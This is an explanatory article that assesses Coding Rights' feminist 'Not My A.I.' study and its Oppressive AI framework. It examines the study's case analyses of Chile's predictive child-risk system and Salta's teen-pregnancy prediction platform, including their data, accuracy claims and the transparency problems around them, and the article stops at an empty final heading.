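# The Oppressive AI study by Coding Rights and its notmy.ai project

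## What is the notmy.ai study, and what does it call oppressive AI?

*Not My A.I.* is a feminist study of the artificial intelligence systems that Latin American governments use in public services. Joana Varon and Paz Peña published it in 2021 for Coding Rights, a Brazilian organisation, and it forms the core of the website notmy.ai. Its main product is the Oppressive AI framework, a set of seven categories for asking whether a government system automates existing oppression. Varon and Peña apply the framework to a Chilean system that scores children by their estimated risk of having their rights violated, and to an Argentine system that officials said could predict teenage pregnancy. Brazil later tried out a version of the Argentine system.

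The study looks at AI in what Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, called the digital welfare state, where the state uses data and automated systems to decide who gets social support and to monitor those who receive it. Alston wrote in 2019 that such systems "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". Many of them use a predictive risk model, a statistical model that learns from past cases and scores each person's chance of a future event. Most of the published criticism came from the United States, where several projects had gone beyond the pilot stage. Varon and Peña also complain that US companies use Latin America as a laboratory for ideas that haven't been tested at home. They suggest this is perhaps because the companies fear criticism in their own country.

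### The authors, their host and the texts

Varon, who works from Rio de Janeiro, founded Coding Rights in 2015, according to LACNIC, the regional internet address registry. Coding Rights describes its perspective on human rights as "collective, transfeminist, decolonial, and antiracist". Transfeminism includes trans people and rejects a fixed division into two genders. The organisation does research, policy advocacy, storytelling and training. Peña is an independent consultant who spent eight years as advocacy director at Derechos Digitales, the digital-rights group whose report on the Chilean system is one of the study's sources.

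The study is part of the Feminist Internet Research Network (FIRN). The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil-society groups that work on internet rights, leads FIRN, and Canada's International Development Research Centre has funded it. APC wants FIRN to build a field of feminist internet research that can "inform and influence activism and policy making". Coding Rights' project, one of eight in the first phase, covered Argentina, Brazil and Chile. FIRN is still running, and APC announced ten new reports from it in March 2026.

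The authors openly say that the research was meant to supply campaigners with arguments. It received little outside checking. The authors thank four people for detailed comments, two of whom, Jac sm Kee and Catalina Alzate, sat on the FIRN advisory committee that helped choose the projects. Fellows and staff at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, where Varon held a fellowship, also commented on a presentation of the work.

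The argument began with the pregnancy platform in the Argentine province of Salta, which Peña and Varon criticized in *Decolonising AI* (2019), an article for GISWatch, APC's series on the information society. They raised three concerns about such systems: they fix an identity on poor people that those people cannot renegotiate, neither specialists nor the affected communities take part in the design, and the builders are "neoliberal consortiums", in which governments buy from or work with companies and universities.

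The seven categories first appeared in the full report, Varon and Peña's *Not My A.I.* (2021). An edited edition, Varon and Peña's *Not My AI* (2022), moved the references into footnotes and tidied the English but kept the categories unchanged. In October 2022 the Carr Center published a discussion paper that summarises some of the findings, Varon and Peña's *Not My A.I.: Towards Critical Feminist Frameworks* (2022). Coding Rights notes in its annual report for 2021, *Hacking Patriarchy Since 2015*, that a companion article on consent was peer reviewed at the journal *Internet Policy Review*.

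Varon and Peña open the report with three research questions. What leads Latin American governments to adopt AI and other algorithmic decision-making in public services? What does this mean for gender equality, cultural diversity, and sexual and reproductive rights? How can feminist theories supply guidelines for balancing the power that these systems enforce? They give the third question the most attention. A good answer to the first would need evidence from inside ministries in several countries, but Varon and Peña rely on press coverage, published criticism, and replies and documents from information requests in Chile and Brazil. They answer that governments have taken up a Silicon Valley story in which technology solves social problems, and that this story suits an older policy of restraining welfare spending. This is a plausible reading of the two cases but only a hypothesis about the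 region as a whole.

### The map of 24 cases

Before the case studies, Varon and Peña mapped AI use in the region through desk research and a questionnaire sent around its digital-rights networks. By April 2021 they had 24 cases in Chile, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, which they sorted into five policy areas: the judicial system, education, policing, social benefits and public health. Several of the cases were pilots or had barely started.

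The map includes only cases that the researchers judged likely to harm gender equality, on its own or in combination with race, class, sexuality, age or territory. It can therefore show that worrying projects existed in six countries, but not how common harm is among government AI systems. The five policy areas may also partly reflect where digital-rights groups were already looking.

The authors concede much of this. *Not My AI* says its record is incomplete because official information is scarce and press announcements "full of shiny promises" are hard to follow up. Its twenty-four cases are enough for its modest stated aim, which was to point to general trends and show that public-sector AI had already arrived and needed scrutiny.

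The publicity dropped some of the report's caution. APC (2022) announced that "In 24 of the projects mapped, research found likely harmful implications" for gender equality. The report describes no larger set from which these 24 were singled out, but a reader could easily infer one from that wording. APC also presents the seven categories as "key findings", although the report uses them as headings for a review of other people's work. Coding Rights' project page, *Why Is Artificial Intelligence a Feminist Issue?*, omits "likely" and describes the map as covering projects "with a harmful approach to gender".

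Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a later register run by the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, gives a sense of how much public-sector AI there is. Its *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* counted 772 systems in 25 countries and territories in July 2025, 63% of them in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico. By its first anniversary, the project had documented more than 1,000 in 27 countries. Dividing the 24 systems on the notmy.ai map by either total would be a mistake, because the register covers a later period and more countries, and a system's absence from the map doesn't mean that Varon and Peña examined and cleared it.

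### The seven categories

Each category comes with a short review of published criticism. Near its end, *Not My AI* turns the categories into questions, but the two don't match one to one. One question covers both race and gender, and another covers both labour and extraction. A further question, whether a system's developers belong to the group it targets, doesn't correspond to any category.

*Surveillance of the poor* means turning poverty and vulnerability into machine-readable data and using those data to decide who gets help. The main source is Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which places the algorithms used in US welfare systems in a long tradition of institutions that contain, monitor and punish poor people. Varon and Peña also cite Cathy O'Neil's observation that the wealthy tend to deal with a person while a machine processes everyone else. They add that class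 has a gender component, and cite research from Colombia on how a family-benefit programme monitors "good mothers".

A closely related category is *automation of neoliberal policies*, where "neoliberal" means smaller welfare budgets, fewer beneficiaries and stricter conditions on those who remain. The chief source is Alston, who argues that digital welfare states grow out of this programme and that people come to see themselves as applicants for a service and no longer as holders of rights. The technical link is targeting, which means giving support only to those judged most in need. An algorithm can separate these people from the rest automatically, as a study by the Colombian foundation Karisma argued about SISBÉN, that country's household-ranking system. The user of the framework asks whether the system automates such a policy.

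These two categories overlap a good deal. Any targeted benefit requires data about poor people, so a country that targets its benefits will tend to fit both, whether it uses machine learning or a spreadsheet.

For *embedded racism*, the Oppressive AI study draws first on a 2020 report by Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on racism. Achiume holds that digital technologies can create and maintain racial exclusion structurally, whether or not anyone intends it. The study also draws on Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019), which describes how new tools reproduce existing injustices while people take them to be more objective than what they replaced. The best-known measurement cited in this part is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest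 on light-skinned men. The question for any system is whether it is likely to reproduce structural racial inequalities. However, face classification and search engines, the subject of another cited work, differ from welfare scoring, and the evidence shows that such bias can occur, not that it does in any particular ministry's model.

*Patriarchal by design* covers sexism, the assumption that everyone is heterosexual, and the sorting of people into two genders. Varon and Peña draw on a 2021 paper by Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at DeepMind, which found that debates on algorithmic fairness had left out sexual orientation and gender identity. Their most direct evidence is Coding Rights' own research, in which Mariah Rafaela Silva and Varon examined the use of face recognition to control access to public services in Brazil. They found little information on error rates and none broken down by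 demographic group, so the government could not know whom it was shutting out.

The broadest category is *colonial extractivism of data bodies and territories*. Data extractivism is the taking of personal data as a free raw material, by analogy with mining. The idea comes from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that companies treat data as if it were there for the taking and present themselves as the only ones able to process it. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) extends the idea to the energy, minerals and cheap labour that AI consumes. Varon and Peña apply it to the lithium of Argentina, Bolivia and Chile and to the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold of the Amazon. A user of the framework asks whether the system depends on extracting data from people and resources from their territories. The category's weakness is that the mining half applies to every system, because every computer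 contains minerals. The data half can distinguish one government system from another, since only some contracts hand citizens' records to a foreign company.

*Precarious labour* is based mainly on *Ghost Work* (2019) by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. They describe the hidden workers who label images and clean databases for low pay, without benefits or job security. The term applies if a system depends on such work. It fits large commercial models better than it fits a risk score that a ministry trains on its own case files, since salaried clerks and social workers may enter that data.

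The last category, *lack of transparency*, draws first on a 2018 toolkit from the AI Now Institute that warns of threats to civil liberties when agencies adopt algorithms without openness and outside oversight. The study then cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argue that looking inside the code is not enough, because a system also consists of people, institutions and places. They also argue that scrutiny should not fall on individuals, who have little time for it. The test is whether the wider community can check the answers to the questions in the other six categories. A government's secrecy therefore counts against its system in this category and also removes the evidence needed to judge it in the others.

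### Why "should it be built?" comes before "is it fair?"

The authors disagree with mainstream AI ethics mainly about which questions to ask first. They would start by asking why a system should be built at all, who asked for it, who profits and who loses. Their example of the mainstream approach is *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey of ethics and rights documents by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It found growing agreement on eight themes, including privacy, accountability and human control of technology. The authors object that none of the eight concerns who holds power.

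Fairness metrics cannot answer such questions. Suppose a risk score is wrong equally often for indigenous children and for everyone else. It is fair by that measure, but it may cover only children whose parents claim benefits, and no comparison within the scored group would show that richer families were left out. Varon and Peña see a similar limit in ethics principles, because these mostly concern how to repair a system whose existence nobody questions. Technology companies like to innovate first and look for harm later, but Varon and Peña want to check for harm before development starts.

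Varon and Peña's objection to the human-rights approach is milder. In the Carr Center paper, they grant that it sets "important goals" but add that "rights are not universally accessed." A rule that treats everyone alike does not address the history that left some people without the means to use it. Their example is data-protection law, which relies on individual consent, although someone who cannot refuse has not freely consented. Their argument draws on anti-colonial feminism, which treats sexism, racism and the legacy of colonial rule as one connected structure, and on the "matrix of domination", sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's term for interlocking oppressions.

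The case for asking the prior question is strong. The study's case against the existing approaches is weaker than its tone suggests, because its framework relies on them. Two of its seven categories draw on the work of two UN human-rights rapporteurs, and transparency appears in both the Berkman Klein list and the study's own. Buolamwini and Gebru's comparison of error rates is the kind of measurement that fairness research produces, and the study criticizes the Brazilian government for not making such a measurement for face recognition. It is fair to call these tools insufficient, but the study's own use of them shows that they are still necessary.

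The answer to the framework's question "should it be built?" also depends on what happens otherwise, but no category covers the alternative. Without an algorithm, a welfare office still decides whom to help, perhaps by an older points system or a caseworker's hunch. Varon and Peña hold that adding automation to a failed system magnifies the oppression in it. That may often be true, because automation reaches more people or because people trust numbers too much, but establishing it would take a comparison with the earlier arrangement.

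### Could any system pass?

The authors say they based the framework on published criticism and "on our findings from the two case-based analyses". They then test it on the same two cases, which is circular. The Chilean system "ticks most of the boxes", and the one from Salta, together with its Brazilian version, ticks them all. Salta's system was the least likely of any to come out well, because Peña and Varon had already criticised it in 2019 for its focus on poor girls, its bias and its lack of accountability, and those criticisms went into the categories.

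The report also has no scoring rule. It does not specify how much evidence is needed to fill a box, whether a box can be partly filled, or how many filled boxes make a system oppressive. Two careful readers with the same documents could disagree about whether a system involves precarious labour or colonial extraction and have no way to settle it.

A more informative test would use a system that ought to pass, such as the round-the-clock virtual assistant at Bogotá's water company, which the Colombian register lists. If such a mundane system collected four or five ticks, the framework would be measuring what AI systems have in common. If it collected one or two, the high counts for Chile and Salta would mean more. Varon and Peña ask whether seven categories are enough to cover the harms, but they do not check whether the framework also flags harmless systems. They suggest that a system might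 escape the label if it exposes the powerful or if its future users help to develop it, but they give no worked example.

The notmy.ai study already responds to most of these objections. It describes its framework as "not written in stone" and "just a general guide for questions" that others should reshape for their own context. Read as a guide, the framework largely survives the circularity objection, because a list of questions is neither true nor false, and people usually draft such lists from cases that went wrong. An activist facing a new welfare algorithm loses nothing by asking who profits from it.

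The reply is a weaker defence of the verdicts. "Ticks all the boxes" sounds like a test result, and Varon has since presented the framework as an assessment tool. In a 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks attached to the G20, Varon, the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock and Timnit Gebru describe it as a way "to assess multilayered harms". For that use, the number of ticks matters little, and the finding against each system is only as strong as the evidence for each box.

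## What did the study find in Chile, and does it hold up?

The Chilean system in the study is the Childhood Alert System (Sistema Alerta Niñez, or SAN). Its risk scores are meant to let municipal staff offer families help before harm occurs. Varon and Peña see it as a new technical form of an old policy of rationing help to the poor. Their criticism of its secrecy and their concern about class bias hold up well, but their claims about race and public spending go further than the evidence.

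### From an election promise to a ranked list

Sebastián Piñera put "Childhood Alert" in his election programme and announced it on 11 March 2018, his first day as president. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2022) at New York University, Chile had been criticised for a decade for protecting children too weakly, and calls were growing for the state to abandon the hands-off approach of the Pinochet years. Piñera's plans also included local childhood offices and a new Undersecretariat for Children.

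The fullest account of what followed is Matías Valderrama's *The Child Alert System* (2021), a study for Derechos Digitales based on tender documents, official reports and information requests. When the social development ministry called for bids, it gave most weight to the bidder's experience. It set no criterion for ethics and left the bidder to identify the ethical problems. The only bid to receive a score won the contract. It was a joint offer of 159 million pesos (about US$231,000) from Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the Auckland team, had already met ministry officials in Santiago, and Valderrama writes that the tender "seems tailored to the sole bidder". In *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, Vaithianathan's group, the Centre for Social Data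 Analytics (CSDA), describes the job more modestly, as a three-month contract to explore whether such a tool was feasible.

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the developers' final report of 2019, which Valderrama obtained through Chile's transparency law. The developers linked government records on about 3.9 million children who were under 16 on 30 June 2016. For each child they assembled 280 variables:

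- 75 on the child's or family's use of programmes run by SENAME, then the national service for child protection and juvenile justice
- 57 on schooling
- 39 on risks in pregnancy and early childhood, from the public programme Chile Crece Contigo
- 37 on the social vulnerability of the neighbourhood
- 32 from the register that households join to claim benefits
- 24 on crime near the home
- 16 on demography and family composition, from the civil registry

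The developers then looked at which children came into contact with SENAME over the next two years. They used this contact as a proxy for a violation of rights, which no database records directly. They trained the models on two thirds of the children and tested them on the rest. They chose LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables that add little to the prediction. It worked best for predicting "separation", meaning that a court had removed the child from the family, usually to a residential home or foster care, or had sent an adolescent to detention. Piñera, however, had talked about catching the first crime or first drug use. The ministry has not disclosed which outcome the working version predicts.

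The local childhood offices began piloting SAN in 2019 in 12 communes (municipal districts). The plan was to recalculate the scores periodically, perhaps monthly. Each office's coordinator receives a list of children in order of risk and divides the cases among case managers, who try three times in ten working days to reach each family. A family can refuse, and the coordinator then moves on to another. If the family accepts, the case manager visits the home, assesses the family and agrees on a care plan that lasts up to four months. By August 2020 the offices were serving 3,354 children.

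The predictive instrument was the main source of cases in November 2020, by the government's own figures. Of the children receiving help that month, 56.8% had come to the offices' attention through the instrument, 32% through Chile Crece Contigo and 11.2% through alerts from local professionals. These figures seem to contradict the government's replies to information requests, which, according to *Not My AI*, describe SAN as an additional tool and not the main one. Valderrama still calls the score "just another input". Officials stress that people make the final decision, and coordinators can depart from the score's order.

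### What the accuracy figures mean

The developers' main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later separated than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and the LASSO models got between 0.88 and 0.95. The developers also found that between 40% and 78% of the separated children had been among the 5% with the highest scores, depending on the version and the age group.

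These are good results for ranking, but most of the children at the top of the list could still be false alarms, because separation is rare. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1,000 out of every 100,000 children will be separated. A model that finds 75% of them in its top 5% produces a list of 5,000 children, of whom 750 will be separated and 4,250 will not. Valderrama points out that the developers did not give a false positive rate. How much the false alarms matter depends on how families take the call. Some of the 4,250 may need help anyway. An unnecessary offer of support does little harm if it is welcome, but it might do more if a parent hears it as an accusation.

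The working system has probably performed worse than the prototype. The developers warned that officials might have edited some records after the cut-off date, which would have put later information into the training data. Much of the model's predictive power also came from SENAME records. For children aged 0 to 3, removing those variables from the all-ages model cut the share of separations it predicted from 69% to 40%. But the offices focus on prevention and exclude children who are already in the SENAME network or before the courts, so some of the reported accuracy concerns children they would have turned away.

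### How using public services can look like risk

An invented example shows the class problem. Two families have the same troubles, and in each the child has a 10% chance of serious harm. The first family claims benefits, uses a public clinic and has attended a state parenting programme. The second pays for a private doctor and therapist. In the model's training data, children with records like the first family's ended up in state care more often, so the model estimates that child's risk at 18% and the other child's at 4%. The office calls only the first family.

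An accuracy test may not expose this error. If the second family's troubles never reach SENAME, the low score counts as correct.

There is some evidence of this pattern in SAN. Valderrama reports a steep socioeconomic gradient in both the outcomes and the predictions. Poorer children were separated from their families more often, and among the children later separated, the models were better at identifying the poorer ones. The size of the gradient is uncertain, because the data included a socioeconomic classification for only 28.5% of the children in the all-ages model. Some of it is surely real, because poorer children also died more often, and the state records deaths whether or not a family uses its services. Even a perfectly fair ranking might therefore have more poor children near the top, and the published figures can't show how much of the gradient comes from greater need and how much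 from greater visibility.

Varon and Peña complain that the developers considered possible discrimination against richer children instead of the stigma on poor ones. This is incomplete, because in a passage that Valderrama quotes, the developers also acknowledge that the model could raise the estimated risk of poorer families. The developers argue that a high score leads to voluntary help, not punishment, so the disparity matters less than it would in a parole decision. That is reasonable, and on this view the richer child loses out in the example. They advised training staff to look harder for risk factors in the wealthier families on the list, but this is a weak remedy because it does nothing for wealthy children whom the model never lists.

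The argument had come up before, over other work by Vaithianathan. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania helps staff decide which calls to a child-welfare hotline to investigate. Virginia Eubanks objected that it had data only on families who used public services, and the county published a point-by-point rebuttal. An earlier project in New Zealand was never used. In 2015 the minister responsible, Anne Tolley, stopped a study that would have scored children without acting on the results, writing "Children are not lab rats" on the briefing paper. Unlike the Allegheny tool, SAN can single out a family nobody has called about, but it leads to an offer the family can decline rather than an investigation.

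### What the government would not release

In reply to an information request, the Chilean government said that a few months into the pilot it saw that it needed to check the model and its training data for bias. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for an audit by Eticas, a Spanish consultancy. The government deserves credit for commissioning the audit, but it refused to disclose the results.

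Valderrama met similar refusals. The ministry would not release performance figures for the working model, or a breakdown by sex, age, class, disability or migrant status of the children the model had flagged. It said a breakdown might identify individuals, which is a weak reason for withholding totals across 12 communes. Officials also said the tool was still a pilot and not yet settled. Valderrama argues that a system most needs outside scrutiny during its trial period.

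The bank has published at least one other audit by the same firm, Eticas. That audit, *Robô Laura*, covers a system that warns hospitals when patients may be deteriorating. The SAN audit still appears to be unpublished. Varon and Peña's case would look quite different depending on whether the SAN audit cleared the system or condemned it.

### Targeting, acceptability, licence and race

Varon and Peña's broadest argument is that SAN automates targeting and that the real aim is to spend less. They are clearly right about the targeting. The ministry itself called SAN a targeting instrument, and the developers wrote that putting the highest-risk families first was an economic as well as an ethical imperative. The claim about spending is doubtful, because SAN arrived together with new offices, new staff and a new family therapy service. Varon and Peña could reply that a universal service would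 have cost more, but they don't present any budget figures.

Valderrama objects to the word "targeting" for almost the opposite reason. An ordinary targeting instrument measures a family's present poverty, whereas SAN estimates the chance of a rare future event. He thinks the familiar label hid how new the model was and helped fit it within the ministry's existing legal powers.

"Service acceptability" is the developers' term for whether families will accept what the offices offer. They advised staff to present the programme positively instead of dwelling on a family's risk factors, and to start with newborns because birth is "a time when families are open to accepting additional support". Varon and Peña read this as a plan to hide the risk score, exploit families' need and replace accountability with better communication. Taken alone, the advice is more innocent than that, because a voluntary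 programme fails if families refuse it, and a case manager who opens with a list of a mother's failings is unlikely to persuade her to join. In the same passage, the developers told the ministry to weigh the need for transparency. They also recommended an evaluation of the pilot, a clear way for families to opt out, and a public document explaining how the ministry protects the scores and whether families can see and correct their data.

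The ministry's conduct is harder to defend. Its consent form mentions data "necessary for the targeting of services" but not a predictive model, a score or a ranking, so a family could sign it without learning why the office had called. Valderrama also found no sign that the ministry had consulted children or parents about the design, or that it had published the document on privacy. The developers had recommended most of the accountability that Varon and Peña wanted, but it was missing from the implementation.

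Their argument about "social licence", meaning broad public acceptance of a use of data, is stronger. The developers conceded that running a predictive algorithm might need separate consent, but thought this mattered less in Chile, where people had for decades let the state use their data to rank households for benefits. But agreeing to a means test doesn't imply agreeing to a forecast of whether one's child will end up in care. Valderrama adds that SAN can draw on records of families who never joined the household register, which covers about 75% of the population. Any licence based on the register doesn't extend to those families.

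The developers wrote, "In the Chilean context, frankly, we do not see similar concerns regarding race". Varon and Peña rightly find this strange. Chilean children's rights groups had warned in January 2019 that the system could stigmatise indigenous people and migrants, and in the 2017 census more than two million people, about one in eight, identified as indigenous. The disparity analysis that Valderrama describes covered socioeconomic level but not ethnicity. But the developers' failure to check for racial bias is not evidence that the model is biased, and neither Varon and Peña nor Valderrama had the data to test it. The breakdown by migrant status would have been a start, but it was refused.

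*Not My AI* also raises the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. Staff might defer to the score because the state had invested in it and designed the offices around it. Varon and Peña say that nobody had studied this in Chile, so it remains a good question rather than a finding.

### Does SAN tick most of the boxes?

Varon and Peña say this verdict holds at least as far as they have investigated SAN. The evidence for each of the seven categories is below.

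| Category | Evidence on SAN | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | Relies heavily on public-service records, detects risk better among poorer children, and can prompt contact with families who asked for nothing | Yes |
| Embedded racism | The developers dismissed the concern; no public test by ethnicity or nationality | Unknown |
| Patriarchal by design | More variables describe mothers than fathers; no public test by sex | Partly |
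| Colonial extractivism of data bodies and territories | The ministry reused records without clear consent, but gave the developers only nameless data on a protected computer | Partly |
| Automation of neoliberal policies | Ranks children for a limited service; no evidence of lower spending | Yes, as targeting |
| Precarious labour | No evidence offered | Not shown |
| Lack of transparency | Unpublished audit, code and performance figures | Yes |

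Three categories fit clearly and two fit in part, so "most" is true only if the partial ones count. The evidence on gender is surprisingly thin for a feminist study. Varon and Peña say little about gender in the Chilean case, and the point about mothers comes from Valderrama, who says it arises because programmes such as Chile Crece Contigo collect more information about them.

### What became of SAN

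The offices continued after the pilot. Law 21.430, on children's rights, made them permanent in March 2022, and the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Informe Tercer Trimestre 2025* (2026) describes a staged expansion to 345 communes, which began with a call to 90 of them in late 2022.

What happened to the model is less clear. A ministry resolution of March 2026, *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información* (2026), refers to a "targeting instrument" that the offices must use to detect risks to children's rights early. The 2022 law requires this instrument, and a decree of the same year regulates it. The resolution lets officials process a child's data for this purpose before the child has any contact with an office, which was SAN's most contentious feature. A separate platform now handles case records, which SAN also handled in the pilot. This suggests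 that SAN's predictive function survived and gained a legal basis. But the resolution does not name SAN, and the present instrument may use a different model or a simpler method.

The undersecretariat that ran SAN reported two automated systems to Chile's transparency watchdog, the Consejo para la Transparencia, for its *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026). Both classify households by socioeconomic position, and neither is SAN. But the watchdog had asked 18 public bodies about systems it had picked out beforehand, so SAN's omission doesn't prove that the ministry has retired it.

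Families may soon have a new way to find out under Chile's new data-protection law, Law 21.719, which set 1 December 2026 as its start date. The law gives people a right to object to decisions based on automated processing, including profiling, that significantly affect them. The ministry could invoke an exception for processing that another law provides for with safeguards. It could also argue that its staff make the decision and the score only informs it. That argument deserves some scepticism if the score still brings in more than half the cases.

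## What did the study find in Salta and Brazil, and does it hold up?

Varon and Peña's other case is the Salta platform (Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social), which the Argentine province of Salta built with Microsoft to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout. They also discuss Brazil, where the federal government tried a version called Projeto Horus. Computer scientists in Buenos Aires found serious errors in the pregnancy model, and later researchers support much of what Varon and Peña say about its treatment of girls. The evidence that the system spread elsewhere is weak, and little about the Brazilian trial became public.

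### From a household survey to a list of names

In 2017, mothers under 19 accounted for more than 18% of births in the province of Salta, or 4,914 children, according to *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023). The provincial Ministry of Early Childhood wanted to identify girls at risk in advance. It relied mainly on data gathered in 2016 and 2017 in low-income districts of the city of Salta. Fieldworkers visited homes, interviewed residents and recorded GPS positions, according to *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023). For minors, the head of the household gave consent.

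The pregnancy data covered each girl's age, ethnicity, country of origin, neighbourhood and any disability. They also included the number of people in her home, whether its bathroom had hot water, whether the head of household had dropped out of school, and whether the girl was or had been pregnant. Interviewers apparently collected nothing on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence. Eticas Foundation, the non-profit sister of the consultancy that audited the Chilean system, gives a larger figure of up to 80 variables, which it takes from a 2018 review of the platform by Juan Ortiz Freuler and Carlos Iglesias for the World Wide Web Foundation.

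The developers used boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a chain of simple questions, such as whether a girl is over 15 and whether her home has hot water. Boosting builds many trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the one before, and combines them into a single prediction. The ministry received a list of girls with a probability of pregnancy for each. In March 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said the government had to go and look for "almost 500 cases of girls".

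It was never clear what would happen when officials found them. Pablo Abeleira, the ministry's technology coordinator, mentioned "family strengthening". When an interviewer asked whether the programme included sex education and contraceptives, he said only that the team passed its results to the relevant departments. Pedace and colleagues conclude that prevention, the project's stated purpose, was missing from the whole process.

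Sources give different dates for the start of the project. *Not My AI* dates the pilot to 2015, Eticas Foundation dates the partnership with Microsoft to June 2017, and the public launch took place at a Microsoft event in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018. All three dates may be right if the province added the prediction models to an older system for collecting social data.

The size of the survey is also uncertain. El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* reported in May 2018 that Facundo Davancens, a Microsoft developer, had written the previous November that it covered more than 200,000 residents, including over 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19. Pedace and colleagues give just under 300,000 people and 12,692 girls. The difference hardly affects the pregnancy model, because the two counts of girls roughly agree.

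### Four figures that measure different things

Urtubey made the platform famous on 11 April 2018, when he announced on national television that the government could predict, five or six years ahead, which girl was "86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". Higher figures also circulated, including one in WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022).

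| Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | Urtubey, on television | One girl's supposed chance of a teenage pregnancy |
| Almost 90% | Abeleira, in a Microsoft announcement | The model's "level of precision" in a pilot in the city of Salta |
| 98.2% | The developers, according to WIRED | The share of predictions that were correct |
| 15% | The World Wide Web Foundation's review, according to Eticas Foundation | The pregnancy model's false positive rate |

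Predicting that one girl has an 86% chance of pregnancy is different from claiming that the model is right 86% of the time. If "false positive rate" has its usual meaning, the 98.2% accuracy and 15% false positive rate can't both describe the same test. A model that wrongly flags 15% of the girls who don't become pregnant could be right about 98.2% of all girls only if nearly nine in ten became pregnant. The two figures probably come from different versions of the model or different data.

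### Why the Buenos Aires laboratory rejected the results

The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires examined a description of the method that Davancens had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. LIAA researchers were criticising the system in the press by May 2018. LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) gives the full argument and identifies three problems.

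The first is a leak between the training data and the test data. Developers normally test a model on records held back from training, as the Chilean team did. The Salta data had far fewer girls with a pregnancy than without, so Davancens balanced the groups with SMOTE, a standard method that creates synthetic examples of the rarer class by slightly varying real ones. But Davancens applied it before splitting the data, so near-copies of the same girl's record could end up in both sets.

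For example, in a hypothetical survey of 1,000 girls, 100 have been pregnant. SMOTE adds eight variations of each of those 100 records, which gives 900 pregnancy records to match the 900 others. The developer then randomly assigns 70% of the 1,800 records to training and 30% to evaluation. The evaluation set contains about 270 pregnancy records, but they all derive from the same 100 girls, and practically every one has a near-copy in the training set. A model that has only memorised its training data will get almost all of them right.

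Now suppose the developer first sets aside the records of 300 real girls, 30 of whom have been pregnant, and applies SMOTE only to the other 700. The same kind of model might identify only 12 of the 30, a success rate of 40% instead of nearly 100%. The faulty test's score also wouldn't show how many names on a real list were false alarms, because half of the test's records are pregnancies, compared with a tenth of the girls in the survey.

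LIAA makes the same point with an imaginary model trained only on girls' names. It would learn nothing useful about pregnancy, but would do very well on a test full of names from its training data. A girl's age, neighbourhood, ethnicity and household details together can identify her almost as well as a name. LIAA concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy. The model may still have done better than guesswork, but the published result is not evidence that it did.

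LIAA also objected that the database missed some pregnancies. Families often hide a teenage pregnancy, and some girls had secret abortions at a time when Argentine law allowed abortion only after rape or when the woman's life or health was at risk. The model therefore learned partly which girls would tell an interviewer about a pregnancy. LIAA considered this problem insurmountable because a better algorithm can't recover what people left out, but its researchers did not measure the bias. Luciana Ferrer, the LIAA researcher whom Varon and Peña quote, contrasts privileged groups that had access to safe abortion with others for whom the subject was taboo. But the survey covered only low-income districts, so the bias would mostly distort comparisons among poor families.

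The remaining problem is that the survey recorded a girl's circumstances and any pregnancy at the same time, whereas a five-year forecast needs information from five years before the pregnancy. If a home is crowded because a teenager has had a baby, the model may use crowding to predict pregnancy even though the pregnancy caused the crowding. LIAA wrote that the system could, at best, identify whether a girl was pregnant already or had been in the past. Because the data came from 2016 and 2017, nobody could have checked Urtubey's "five or six years" claim by April 2018.

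### How the ministry and Microsoft defended the platform

The ministry replied to LIAA's criticism when Ortiz Freuler and Iglesias asked. Officials said that the model on GitHub had reused training data for evaluation but that the current one used "independent" databases. They considered the data suitable because they regularly updated and retrained the model, which produced only probabilities. They also denied that the database was biased, saying that they intended the model to make predictions only about vulnerable populations, which were the ministry's area of work.

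The ministry's reply about independent databases may be true. LIAA had reviewed only a document, not the working system, and the 15% false positive rate could come from a later, sounder test. But the ministry didn't publish the model's design or the databases, so outsiders couldn't check. Pedace and colleagues call the explanation ad hoc and note that the GitHub document later disappeared, although an archived copy survives. Retraining doesn't solve the timing problem, because the newer data also describes the girls at a single point in time. The ministry could have solved it by following the same girls for years. The ministry's last point is a fair reason for leaving out rich girls, but it doesn't address pregnancies that poor families concealed.

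Microsoft called the project innovative and stressed that people gave their information voluntarily. It presented the system as a way to warn the government so that officials could work on prevention. In WIRED, Ana Pérez Declercq, director of the Observatory of Violence Against Women, questioned how free the choice was, since families relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

Ortiz Freuler and Iglesias asked the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's impact, and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy. The ministry did none of this, according to Hagerty and colleagues.

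### What Varon and Peña add

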